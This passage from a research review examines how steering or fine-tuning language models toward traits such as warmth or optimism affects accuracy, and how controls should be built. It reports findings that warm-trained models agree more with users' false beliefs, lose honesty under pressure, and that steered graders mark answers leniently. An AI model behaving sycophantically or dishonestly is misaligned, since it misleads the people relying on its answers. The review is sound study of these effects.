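| The same trait by prompt | The prompted model loses as much | Altering the activations does the damage |
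| Fine-tuning on the same data without the trait | This model loses less | The data or the extra training does the damage |

**Random vectors.** Equal length does not guarantee equal disruption. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure disruption by how far a push shifts the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text. For a small push along a vector v,

disruption ≈ ½ × α² × vᵀFv

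The matrix F measures how sensitive those probabilities are to pushes in each direction. Doubling α quadruples the disruption. At the same α and length, a vector that points in more sensitive directions disrupts the model more.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how sharply a model's output responds to pushes in different directions, and found that the sharpest direction was between 50 and 3,727 times as sharp as the flattest. For behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal, the 15 sharpest directions typically accounted for 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 0.4% (15 ÷ 4,096) of its squared length in those directions. Random vectors will therefore tend to do less damage than a trait vector of the same length, and a researcher could wrongly blame the trait for the difference.

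A better match is to scale each random vector until it disrupts unrelated text as much as the trait vector does. Raj did this, and so did Luo and colleagues, but both used the random vectors to check whether steering changed the intended behavior. To measure whether a trait lowers capability, the researcher also has to give the capability test to the randomly steered models.

One random vector is not enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector lowered the rate of the behavior under study by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two high strengths. The random vector's strength also should not be tuned to the task. When Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues trained the strength to vary with context in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), even a random direction could produce the target behavior on several tasks.

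Some researchers make a control vector from the trait's own examples by randomly swapping which answer in each pair counts as showing the trait. This keeps more of the original vector's properties, but the result is sometimes too similar to the original. A quarter of the shuffled vectors that Luo and colleagues made had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If such a vector also lowers the score, the trait may still be the cause.

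When Sprejer and colleagues asked for the same 14 styles in the prompt, accuracy did not fall. They conclude that the steering mechanism, more than the styles themselves, caused the loss of accuracy under steering. But the prompted models also showed the styles less strongly. On a five-point scale, the smaller model's average style score was 2.78 with no instruction, 2.98 with a prompt and 3.34 with steering. In the larger model, prompting raised the average only from 3.09 to 3.11. A model whose style hardly changed provides little evidence about how the style affects accuracy. The comparison would be convincing if the prompted and steered models showed the styles equally strongly.

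Shi and colleagues made three training sets from 15,870 public conversations with ChatGPT: one with the original replies as a control, one with the replies rewritten to be warm, and one with the tone fitted to the topic. They used the same training settings for all three. Training on the original replies also lowered several scores, so comparing the warm model with the model before training would have made that loss look like an effect of warmth.

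The control is still imperfect, since rewriting can change a reply's length and content as well as its tone. A closer control would have the same model rewrite the replies in a neutral tone. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data from none to all. A researcher could also vary the share of warm replies this way while keeping the amount of training fixed. If the loss grew with the share of warm replies, something in those replies would have to be causing it.

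### Steering in both directions

The opposite-trait control is cheap with steering, because the researcher only has to reverse the sign of α. Call the change in score from the unsteered model Δ+ at +α and Δ− at −α. Then

directional part = (Δ+ − Δ−) ÷ 2

shared part = (Δ+ + Δ−) ÷ 2

The effect of steering on a score can be split into a directional part, which changes sign when the steering is reversed, and a shared part, which does not. In an invented example, steering toward optimism changes a score by −0.10 and steering toward pessimism changes it by −0.06. The directional part is (−0.10 + 0.06) ÷ 2 = −0.02, and the shared part is (−0.10 − 0.06) ÷ 2 = −0.08. Most of the drop under optimism is therefore not specific to optimism.

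The two parts correspond to the slope and the curvature of the score. Write P(α) for the score at steering strength α. If the score changes smoothly and α is small, a second-order expansion gives

P(α) ≈ P(0) + aα + bα²

where a is the slope at zero and b is half the second derivative there. Subtracting P(0) gives the two changes:

Δ+ ≈ aα + bα²

Δ− ≈ −aα + bα²

Half the difference between the two changes is aα, the directional part, and half their sum is bα², the shared part. A second run at half the strength can check the approximation. In the example, the directional part should shrink to −0.01 and the shared part to −0.02, so the loss from steering toward optimism should fall from 0.10 to 0.03. If the result is very different, the original α was too large for the expansion, though the researcher can still split the two changes in the same way.

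Raj's free-text hallucination test is a real example of a mostly shared effect. The unsteered models averaged 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering either toward or away from hallucination raised the average to about 2.08. Raj chose the steering strength separately for each direction, so the formulas fit only roughly.

Both parts are subject to chance, but the shared part has the larger error because the unsteered score cancels out only in the directional part. With 171 questions, a standard error of 3.7 points for each score and no pairing, the standard error is about 2.6 points for the directional part and about 4.5 for the shared part. Neither −2 nor −8 points would then be clearly different from zero.

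The directional and shared parts of the loss don't cleanly separate the trait's effect from the intervention's. The shared part can include harm from the trait, because a moderate level of the trait may be best for the task. Suppose a model starts with a compassion score of 90, the level at which it answers worried patients best. It loses marks at 97 because it gushes and at 72 because it is curt. This loss is largely shared, yet the trait caused all of it. The directional part isn't purely the trait's effect either, because anything else the vector encodes, such as vagueness, reverses along with the trait.

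Random vectors help separate the two explanations of a shared loss. In the invented example, if random vectors with the same disruption lower the score by 0.07 on average, almost all of the shared 0.08 is the effect of any push of that kind. If they lower it by only 0.01, the remaining 0.07 needs another explanation, and a good candidate is that the model performs best at a middle level of the trait. The researcher can then prompt the model toward each end of the trait, without changing the activations directly. If the score again falls in both directions, the case for a best middle level is much stronger.

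### A checklist for reading a study

- **Trait change:** Look for trait scores before and after. A value of α is not enough.
- **Test:** Check which kind of cost it can reveal. A knowledge test cannot rule out sycophancy.
- **Unreadable answers:** Find out whether the researchers counted them as wrong or left them out, and how many there were in each setting.
- **Grader:** If a language model graded the answers, see whether anyone checked that tone did not affect its marks.
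- **Sample size:** Count different questions, not answers. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points with 100 questions and 1.6 with 1,000.
- **Comparison:** Prefer paired differences with confidence intervals, and be wary of one striking trait out of many.
- **Controls:** For steering, look for the opposite direction, several random vectors and a prompted version with as much of the trait. For fine-tuning, look for the same data without the trait.
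- **Both directions:** If both lower the score, suspect the intervention first, then check whether a moderate level of the trait suits the task best.

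## What steering toward traits did to performance

Three studies from early 2026 steered language models toward various traits and measured their performance on ordinary tasks. Wu and Henriksson added trait vectors and tested the models on school questions. Sprejer and colleagues changed autoencoder features and used exam questions. Chen and colleagues changed neurons and ran six standard benchmarks. Performance fell in all three studies, and some of the worst losses came from traits that ought to be harmless, such as being serious, educational or reserved.

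### School answers

Wu and Henriksson took ten prompts from a public set of short-answer questions. They gave each model the prompt, any source text and the marking scheme. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked the answers, and the researchers rescaled the marks to a scale of 0 to 1. The effect of a trait is the average mark with steering minus the average mark without it.

| Model | Average size of the effect, seven traits | Largest loss | Significant effects, out of 14 |
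|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.172 | 0.420 (humorous) | 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | between the other two | 0.443 (evil) | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.021 | 0.063 (hallucinating) | 0 |

A loss of 0.42 is more than one mark on a three-mark question. The 0.021 for the largest model could be chance alone, because it is an average of absolute effects, which random variation makes positive even if steering does nothing. If scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.2, chance would produce an average of about 0.02 with 100 answers in each setting.

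Optimism was not the most harmful trait in any model. In Qwen3-32B, its effect was not significant and was no larger than 0.063 in either direction. In Qwen3-4B, steering toward the opposite of each of seven traits, including politeness, lowered the marks. In many cases, steering toward a trait and steering toward its opposite both made the answers worse, and Wu and Henriksson conclude that the vectors often disturb the model more than they control its style.

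The damage depended heavily on the subject. In Qwen3-4B, the average effect was 3.7 times as large on language-arts prompts (0.261) as on science prompts (0.070). Steering hardly changed the scores on a question about how substances cross a cell membrane, which has a short list of right answers. An essay about a story requires the writer to choose evidence and build an argument, and some steered models invented their evidence.

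The ratio for Qwen3-32B was 11 (from effects of 0.105 and 0.010), but it deserves less weight. The language-arts figure is five times the model's overall average, so gains on some prompts probably offset losses on others, though chance would produce the same pattern.

The opposite-trait control suggests that the steering itself lowered performance, at least in the smallest model. But the study didn't test random vectors or use prompts to elicit the traits, so it can't show how much of the large loss from steering toward humor came from the jokes.

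### Exam questions

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. The user describes a style, such as "empathetic and supportive". The tool generates examples with and without that style, finds the autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses values for those features. The researchers used the tool's default strength throughout.

| Method | Style score, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Style score, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
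|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Steering | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Steering and prompt | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Prompting alone barely changed the smaller model's style, so the last row, which combines prompting with steering, is a better test for that model. Adding the prompt to the steering strengthened the style and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. If the styles themselves had caused the loss, a stronger style should have lowered accuracy further. The prompt may have helped accuracy in some other way, though on its own it added only about 2 points. The same test isn't possible for the larger model because adding the prompt weakened its style.

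Accuracy varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. In the smaller model, it stayed at about 61% with steering toward concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers. It fell to 33.3% for "emotional and empathetic", 32.2% for humorous and 24.7% for educational, which is about the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. In the larger model, the motivational style cut accuracy to 36.3%, while the educational style left it at 62.0%.

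Steering toward the warm styles may have hurt performance more than steering toward diplomacy simply because it changed the models' answers more. Their ordinary answers already scored 4.0 to 4.6 out of 5 for diplomacy, so steering had little left to change. They scored only 1.0 to 1.2 for emotional, empathetic and motivational style, and steering typically raised those scores to between 4 and 5. The researchers tried only one steering strength, so they couldn't compare styles after equal changes.

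Steering also made the answers less coherent. On a five-point scale, average coherence dropped from 4.57 to 2.24 in the smaller model and from 4.95 to 3.89 in the larger one. Answers with a coherence near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for answers with a coherence of 5. Motivational teachers usually write coherently, so when a model steered to be motivational doesn't, the steering is a more likely cause than the trait.

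### Reasoning and instructions

Chen and colleagues ran their ten Big Five settings on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and on five sizes of Qwen2.5. Two of their benchmarks, IFEval and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), gave the clearest results. IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as those about length or format. BBH is a set of puzzles that require several steps of reasoning.

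Every setting raised the average IFEval score and lowered the average BBH score. The BBH losses varied widely and reached 39.5 points for low extraversion. All four models got worse at BBH under every setting. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, whether a setting helped or hurt depended more on the model.

The gain on IFEval is odd, because carelessness should not make a model better at following instructions. The unsteered models passed only 34% to 48% of the tests, so they had plenty of room to improve, and steering may have changed something simple, such as answer length. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used trait vectors on one of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B, and the model's IFEval scores fell modestly. The traits were different, but the contrast makes it unlikely that having a personality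 helps a model follow instructions.

For Llama-3-8B, the study also lists the best result any single setting achieved on each benchmark. On BBH, MuSR and GSM8K (grade-school math), the best result equals the unsteered model's score, so no personality improved the model's performance on these three.

Chen and colleagues then tried to use the differences between settings to improve performance, with a method they call dynamic persona routing. They split each benchmark into a reference set, with 90% of the questions, and a test set. For each test question, the method finds the most similarly worded reference question and recommends every personality setting under which the model had answered that reference question correctly.

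This method scored 78.7% on MuSR, against 54.1% for the best single setting, and 52.3% on GPQA, against 42.0%. The researchers counted a "hit" whenever at least one recommended setting answered the question correctly, so these figures are not ordinary accuracy. A user would have to choose one answer without knowing which was right.

This rule can inflate a score even if the model only guesses. One guess at a four-option question is right 25% of the time. If a method recommends five settings and the model guesses independently under each, at least one guess is right 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time. Settings of the same model often give the same answer, so the real inflation is smaller. A fair test would limit the method to one setting, or apply the same rule to random sets of settings of the same size.

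Even with this generous scoring, routing did worse than the unsteered model on two benchmarks, scoring 62.1% against 63.4% on BBH and 67.2% against 72.2% on GSM8K.

### Steering that cost less

If the way of steering causes the damage, a better way should produce the same trait with less damage. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this with emotions instead of traits. They steered Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, using vectors built by the same method from the same data. When they added the vectors at every layer, 70% of the answers expressed the intended emotion, and the writing scored 1.6 out of 5 for fluency. When they added them at only two middle layers, with a larger multiplier, 75% of the answers expressed the emotion, and fluency rose to 4.3.

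The quality of the vector matters too. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built vectors for the Big Five traits and several other behaviors from different numbers of example pairs, and steered with all of them at α = 2. Vectors built from a single pair lowered the MMLU score of a 70-billion-weight Llama by 60% of its original value. With 89 pairs, the loss was 8%. The two examples in a pair also differ in accidental ways, such as topic and phrasing, and averaging over more pairs cancels much of this. Averaging also shortens the vector, so part of the improvement probably came from weaker steering.

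Researchers can also trim a finished vector. Azizi and colleagues remove the small part that lies along the sharpest directions, where a push is most likely to do damage. The trimmed vector still points almost the same way as the original, typically with a cosine of at least 0.97 between them.

Each layer of a language model contains a few dozen attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. The layer adds their outputs to the activations it received. Ordinary steering changes this total, which also includes the facts and grammar the model is using. Izawa and colleagues looked for the heads that contribute most to a trait. Within each of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in one layer stood out for all six traits studied, including humor, sycophancy and passion.

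They then steered only those heads and compared the result with steering at the usual place. They measured the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or above. For humor in Qwen, the usual method reached 17.8 and steering the three heads reached 60.7. Each model was tested on strengthening and suppressing the same six traits, and steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of the 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. One exception was making things up in Llama, where steering the heads reached 38.5 and adding the vector to the total just after the attention heads reached 56.3.

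The same study shows that a knowledge test can easily miss the damage. Ordinary steering changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths that made the models' writing incoherent. The models that Sprejer and colleagues tested had to write out their reasoning before answering, which may be why their MMLU scores fell much further.

**Layers.** *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports small performance losses with a more careful choice of layers. For each trait, the method first finds the layer that responds most strongly to a small push. During use, it also picks the layer that responds most to the current prompt. It steers both layers, with 80% of the weight on the first and 20% on the second. This separated high from low levels of a trait better than steering either layer alone.

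Before steering, Llama-3-8B scored 4.2 out of 5 for agreeableness on a personality questionnaire. Steering toward high agreeableness raised that score to 4.5, lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.92 points and left accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, unchanged. Steering toward low agreeableness reduced the score to 1.3 with no measurable loss of accuracy on either test. MMLU accuracy rose by 0.45 points, and ARC-Challenge accuracy was unchanged. Across all ten settings, the changes ranged from −2.21 to +0.45 points on MMLU and from −6 to +2 on the 500 science questions, where a difference of 2 points is well within chance.

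**Tokens.** Steering can also leave most of the text alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that made it dismissive of upset users, then steered it back toward compassion. One of their methods checks each token before changing it. Let v be the trait direction, scaled to length 1, ρ the position of the token's activations along it, and m the boundary between compassionate and dismissive text. Then

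h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, if ρ is below m

and otherwise the activations stay as they are. Suppose that m = 10 and α = 1. A token at 4 moves to 16, a token at 9 moves to 11, and a token at 12 does not move. Text that is already compassionate therefore gets no push at all.

The mirror method, another selective method, and ordinary steering, which steers every token, all brought compassion scores to between 71 and 78 out of 100. Ordinary steering lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of chat quality the most, while the mirror method preserved them best. The other selective method did nearly as well, losing capability only when the researchers steered Llama toward honesty. Since all three methods produced similar compassion, most of the difference in capability loss must come from the method.

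*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tests a way to keep a model from learning sycophancy or hallucination from bad training data. Researchers add the trait's vector during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait, and then remove the vector. MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs as they varied the vector's strength. The protection was only partial. At the highest strength, sycophancy scores were still between 28% and 76% in the three models.

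Some of these performance losses are small because of how researchers chose their settings. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* used the highest strength at which fluency stayed at least 3.5 out of 5. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) excluded any setting that made the model more than 50% worse at predicting text. A developer would do the same. But these results describe the best that steering can do, while Sprejer and colleagues describe what a customer gets from the default setting.

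The choice of steering strength matters because performance can fall quickly as strength increases. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), MMLU scores held up at steering scales below 50, dropped sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. All the methods compared followed this pattern.

Raj measured how often steering can keep the drop in test scores within a fixed number of points. He tested 56 combinations of four models, seven behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal, and two steering directions. For each, he looked for the strongest effect he could get without lowering the score on any of three multiple-choice tests by more than this limit, then checked the chosen setting on new questions.

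| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

Steering with almost no loss of performance was therefore rare. A developer who could accept a loss of 3 points could usually steer within that limit, although mathematics scores, which the limit did not cover, often fell further. Meeting a 1-point limit was hard partly because Raj required confidence that the loss was within the limit, which is difficult to establish with small samples.

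### Whether larger models lose less

In the school test, the average effect in Qwen3-4B was eight times that in Qwen3-32B. This suggests that steering harms larger models less, though the doses may have differed. Size is not the only factor, since the largest loss Wu and Henriksson found was in gpt-oss-20b, which has five times as many weights as Qwen3-4B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token.

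Chen and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the effects on reasoning and mathematics peaked at 7 billion weights and nearly vanished at 14 billion. The small effects in the smallest models aren't evidence of robustness, because their scores had little room to fall. The 0.5-billion model scored only 11.7% on BBH before steering. The small effects at 14 billion are more interesting, because that model started with a higher score than the 7-billion model and could have lost more. Effects on instruction-following stayed large at both 7 and 14 billion.

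In the Auto Steer experiment, steering lowered accuracy by 17.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 12.1 points in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's style also changed less, so its advantage is smaller when measured per point of style gained. By that measure, it lost about 25 points of accuracy, compared with about 32 for the smaller model.

Hao and colleagues found opposite effects of model size in two tests. As they raised the steering strength (α), the writing of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became incoherent at a much lower strength than that of a 70-billion-parameter one. But at α = 2, with vectors built from 89 pairs, the larger model's MMLU score fell by 8.4% while the smaller model's rose by 3.7%. They conclude that larger models resist damage better, which fits their coherence results but not their MMLU results.

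In the Qwen3 experiment described earlier, an apparent trend with size vanished under matched doses and better scoring, which is a reason to suspect the same problem here. Larger models may well lose less performance, as most of these results suggest. To establish that, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same amount of a trait and then compare how much performance each one loses.

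### Effects that follow the trait

The effect of steering toward a trait is clearest in the second half of the school study, where Wu and Henriksson had the steered models grade answers instead of writing them. Each model marked 4,500 answers under all 15 settings. In all three models, graders steered toward evil or impoliteness gave lower marks than the unsteered grader, and graders steered toward good or optimism gave higher ones. In Qwen3-32B, the optimistic grader was the most lenient, with marks 0.023 higher on average.

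General disruption can't easily explain this pattern, because steering toward good and toward evil along the same vector shifted the graders' marks in opposite directions. The pattern also fits the traits, since an optimistic reader tends to judge a doubtful answer generously. In the two Qwen models, marks shifted by only 0.03 at most in either direction, but in gpt-oss-20b, steering the grader toward good raised marks by 0.233, enough to turn many failing answers into passes.

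Whether leniency makes grading worse depends on how accurate the unsteered grader was. The researchers compared steered graders with the unsteered one, not with human markers, so a lenient grader could have been more accurate. If the unsteered marks were about right, an optimistic grader would hide gaps in what students know. A better steering method would not fix that, because the leniency comes from the optimism itself.

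Agreeableness did not reduce performance in the Big Five experiment. Chen and colleagues subtracted each model's score at the low end of a trait from its score at the high end, then averaged the differences across models and benchmarks.

| Trait | High end minus low end, in points |
|---|---|
| Openness | +11.17 |
| Extraversion | +10.42 |
| Agreeableness | +6.50 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 |
| Neuroticism | −1.86 |

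The agreeable models did better than the disagreeable ones. The more desirable end of every other trait also did better, counting calm as more desirable than nervous. But on BBH both the agreeable and disagreeable models scored below the unsteered one, so the comparison doesn't show that adding agreeableness improves a model. Assistant models also start out agreeable, so making them disagreeable moves them further from their normal state and may disrupt them more.

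The gap also seems to depend on the method. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* steered Llama-3-8B toward high and low agreeableness, the disagreeable version scored 1.4 points higher on MMLU, and the two versions tied on ARC-Challenge. Chen and colleagues used mostly different tests, but if agreeableness had a large, general benefit or harm, it should have appeared in at least one of these two.

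Comparing real vectors with random ones could resolve much of this, but none of the three main studies reports doing so. In Raj's experiments, real vectors shifted the intended behavior by 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while equally disruptive random vectors barely shifted it. The real vectors therefore do encode the behavior, but that comparison can't show how much a random vector would reduce accuracy.

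## What training for warmth did to accuracy

Companies that want a friendly chatbot usually train it to be friendly, so the side effects of fine-tuning matter more to most users than those of steering. Researchers have studied these side effects most closely for warmth, and the two main experiments, both published in 2026, seem to contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that training language models to be warm makes them less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained models on the same kind of conversations without adding warmth, and those models became less accurate by about as much.

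### How many more errors the warm models made

Ibrahim and colleagues drew 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. The sample was spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and requests that ChatGPT refused. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts, and the researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. They then trained five models from 2024, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

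The researchers measured warmth with an automatic score that compares how probable a reply is after words such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after words such as "The stranger said". The score rose quickly during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

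The test had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. In some versions, the researchers added a sentence in which, for example, the user expressed an emotion or said they believed a wrong answer. The table gives the warm models' error rate minus the original models' error rate, averaged over models and tasks.

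| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

On plain questions, the gap was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9). The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so an extra 7 points is a lot. It is also far more than chance would produce with 1,625 questions and five models.

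The article's abstract gives a much larger increase in error rate, 10 to 30 percentage points. The article doesn't show how it got this range, which probably describes the worst combinations of model, task and added sentence. No average in the table exceeds 12.1 points, and the average for plain questions, 7.4 points, is a better estimate of the typical effect on an ordinary question.

Sycophancy can explain only part of the loss. The warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief and 7.4 points more when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.6. In another of the study's comparisons, the gap was 12.1 points when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion and 6.8 with neither, a difference of 5.3. Most of the gap was therefore there even when the user stated no opinion to agree with, so something besides a reluctance to contradict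 people must also have gone wrong.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and longer replies were right slightly more often. When Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, the gap shrank only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The main control was to train three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. This suggests that the warm replies caused the loss of accuracy, rather than fine-tuning on these conversations in general.

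For GPT-4o, warm and cold training differed in learning rate, which scales each update to the weights. Cold training tended to make the model unstable, so the researchers used a rate 40% as large as the one for warm training. The two open models had identical settings for both.

The researchers also gave the three models without warmth training the instructions GPT-4o had followed to make the replies warm, this time as a system prompt. Errors rose again, though less consistently. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 points in Llama-70b. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so damage from training can't explain these losses.

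The prompt's wording might explain some of them, however. Shi and colleagues tested these same instructions alongside a prompt they wrote themselves, which told the model to put emotional connection above everything else. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two prompts produced almost equally empathetic counseling replies, but very different losses:

| System prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | Empathy, 1 to 5 | Common misconceptions | Medical exam questions |
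|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.47 | 74.3% | 55.0% |
| Emotional connection first | 4.69 | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| Instructions from the warmth experiment | 4.67 | 57.9% | 42.6% |

With the amount of empathy matched, the instructions from the warmth experiment lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 points more than the emotional prompt did. The warmth instructions are longer and ask for an informal style with conversational asides, as if to a close friend. The pattern was the same for GPT-4o-mini on trivia, where accuracy was 73.2% with the plain prompt, 72.0% with the emotional prompt and 62.0% with the warmth instructions, although the emotional prompt produced more empathy. An automatic check for the exact answer scored the trivia, so it could have marked a correct answer wrong because the model paraphrased it in a chatty style.

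Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm only where appropriate preserved its accuracy but made it less warm. In a test by Shi and colleagues, trivia accuracy stayed at 74.6%, while empathy in counseling replies fell from 3.67 to 3.35.

### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen3-8B from DeepSeek that reasons before it answers. They used ChatGPT's original replies as a control.

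The DeepSeek model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell 27 points, from 82% to 55%, after training on the original replies. It fell 23 points after training on warm replies. Chat replies rarely contain the long working that such a model normally writes, so training on either kind may have taught it to reason less.

The next table averages the changes across the three models. The last column shows results from a later experiment, in which the researchers used warm replies to questions that resembled the tests.

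| Test | ShareGPT, original replies | ShareGPT, warm replies | Task-matched, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | −13 | −8 | −2 |
| Common misconceptions | −7 | −6 | −1 |
| Trivia | −7 | −7 | −1 |
| Medical exam questions | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Medical reasoning | −8 | −9 | −1 |
| Honesty under pressure | −3 | +5 | −15 |

In the first five rows, training on the warm replies lowered accuracy no more than training on the originals, to within a point. The warm replies made two of the models much warmer. On the five-point empathy scale, Llama's score rose from 3.47 to 4.28 and the DeepSeek model's from 3.55 to 4.49.

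The mathematics figures for Llama deserve little weight. Its starting score was only 39%, and there are signs that this reflects how the model answered more than what it could do. The system prompt asked for direct, concise answers, so the model may have skipped intermediate steps. On a smaller set of questions, its score rose from 44% to 55% when the prompt included an emotional sentence such as "I'm so frustrated right now", which gives no help with the mathematics. The 14-point loss after training on the original replies and the 2-point gain after training on warm ones may also reflect changes in how much of its working the model wrote out.

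### Why the two controls disagree

Training a model to be cold did little harm to its accuracy in one study, but training on unaltered replies did a lot of harm in the other. Neither team ran the other's control, so any explanation for the different results is an inference from how the experiments differed.

**Amount of training.** Ibrahim and colleagues went through 1,617 conversations twice, 16 at a time. If each conversation counts as one example, that makes about 200 updates. Shi and colleagues went through 15,870 conversations once, 32 at a time, or about 500 updates, with twice the learning rate. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights:

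200 × 0.00001 = 0.002

500 × 0.00002 = 0.010

By this measure, the second team trained about five times as hard.

The cold control covered Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, but not Llama-8b, the only model whose general knowledge score fell after warm training. All of the models in the other study were about as small as Llama-8b.

GPT-4o wrote the warm replies in the first study, while the unaltered ShareGPT replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier. Learning to imitate an older model can make a newer one worse. If that happened here, training on the original replies should do more harm than training on rewritten ones. It did more harm in mathematics, but hardly any more in the other knowledge tests.

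Cold replies are more direct than ordinary ones, so the models trained on them are not a neutral control. Cold training made Llama-70b more accurate. Part of the gap between warm and cold models may therefore come from an improvement in the cold ones.

In the warmth experiment, GPT-4o graded free-text answers and could accept a correct answer in any wording. Many tests in the other study required a letter or an exact match, and a model newly trained to chat may be worse at answering in that form.

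In the task-matched experiment, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write warm replies to 4,803 questions, most of them from the training portions of data sets like those in their tests. When they trained the same models on these replies with the same settings, most of the losses disappeared. The models' small size alone therefore can't explain the losses.

They credit the match between the training questions and the tests. That is plausible, but they also changed other things. With 4,803 examples, training made only about 150 updates instead of 500, and GPT-4o wrote all of the replies. Scores also held up on trivia and common misconceptions, which the training questions didn't cover. Lighter training or better replies could explain that as easily as the choice of questions.

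Two more training runs could separate these explanations. The first would use 4,803 randomly chosen ShareGPT conversations with their original replies, and the second would use the same conversations after GPT-4o had rewritten the replies in a neutral tone. If the first run did little harm, the amount of training would be the likely cause. If only the second run did little harm, the author of the replies would matter more.

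### What better data did not fix

Honesty got worse in the task-matched experiment. The test first establishes what the model believes, then pressures it to write something that contradicts that belief, such as an article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. After training for warmth, the honesty score fell by 0.23 in Llama, 0.09 in Qwen3 and 0.13 in the DeepSeek model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

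With 125 prompts, and treating the scores as independent, these drops are about 3.8, 1.6 and 2.1 standard errors. The drop in Llama is clear and the other two are less certain, though scores fell in all three models. The researchers also trained models on the same questions with the tone fitted to the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when correcting the user and warm for emotional support. This version was more honest than the uniformly warm one in every model, by 15, 29 and 7 points.

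This looks like harm caused by being warm about everything, but the task-matched experiment had no version with a neutral tone for comparison. The ShareGPT experiment did, and its warm models were more honest than the neutral ones in all three cases, by 8, 2 and 15 points. Warmth may harm honesty only in combination with some kinds of training data.

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. They rated the replies mainly on empathy. The empathy of Qwen2.5-7B's counseling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92, and its mathematics score stayed at 87%, but its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. This resembles the warmth experiment, where mathematics also held up while factual answers got worse. But the reinforcement learning result comes from a single training run without a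 control.

Their work is less informative about sycophancy. They asked the model questions on philosophy, politics and research after the user had described their own views, and counted how often it chose a different answer from the user's. Llama did so only 3.7% of the time before any training. A score that low can barely fall, so the test could not have detected the increase in sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Many of the questions also have no correct answer. According to its title, empathy is not to blame for declines in "factuality and reliability", but the study's evidence is much better for factual knowledge than for resisting a user's false belief.

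### Warm replies to difficult people

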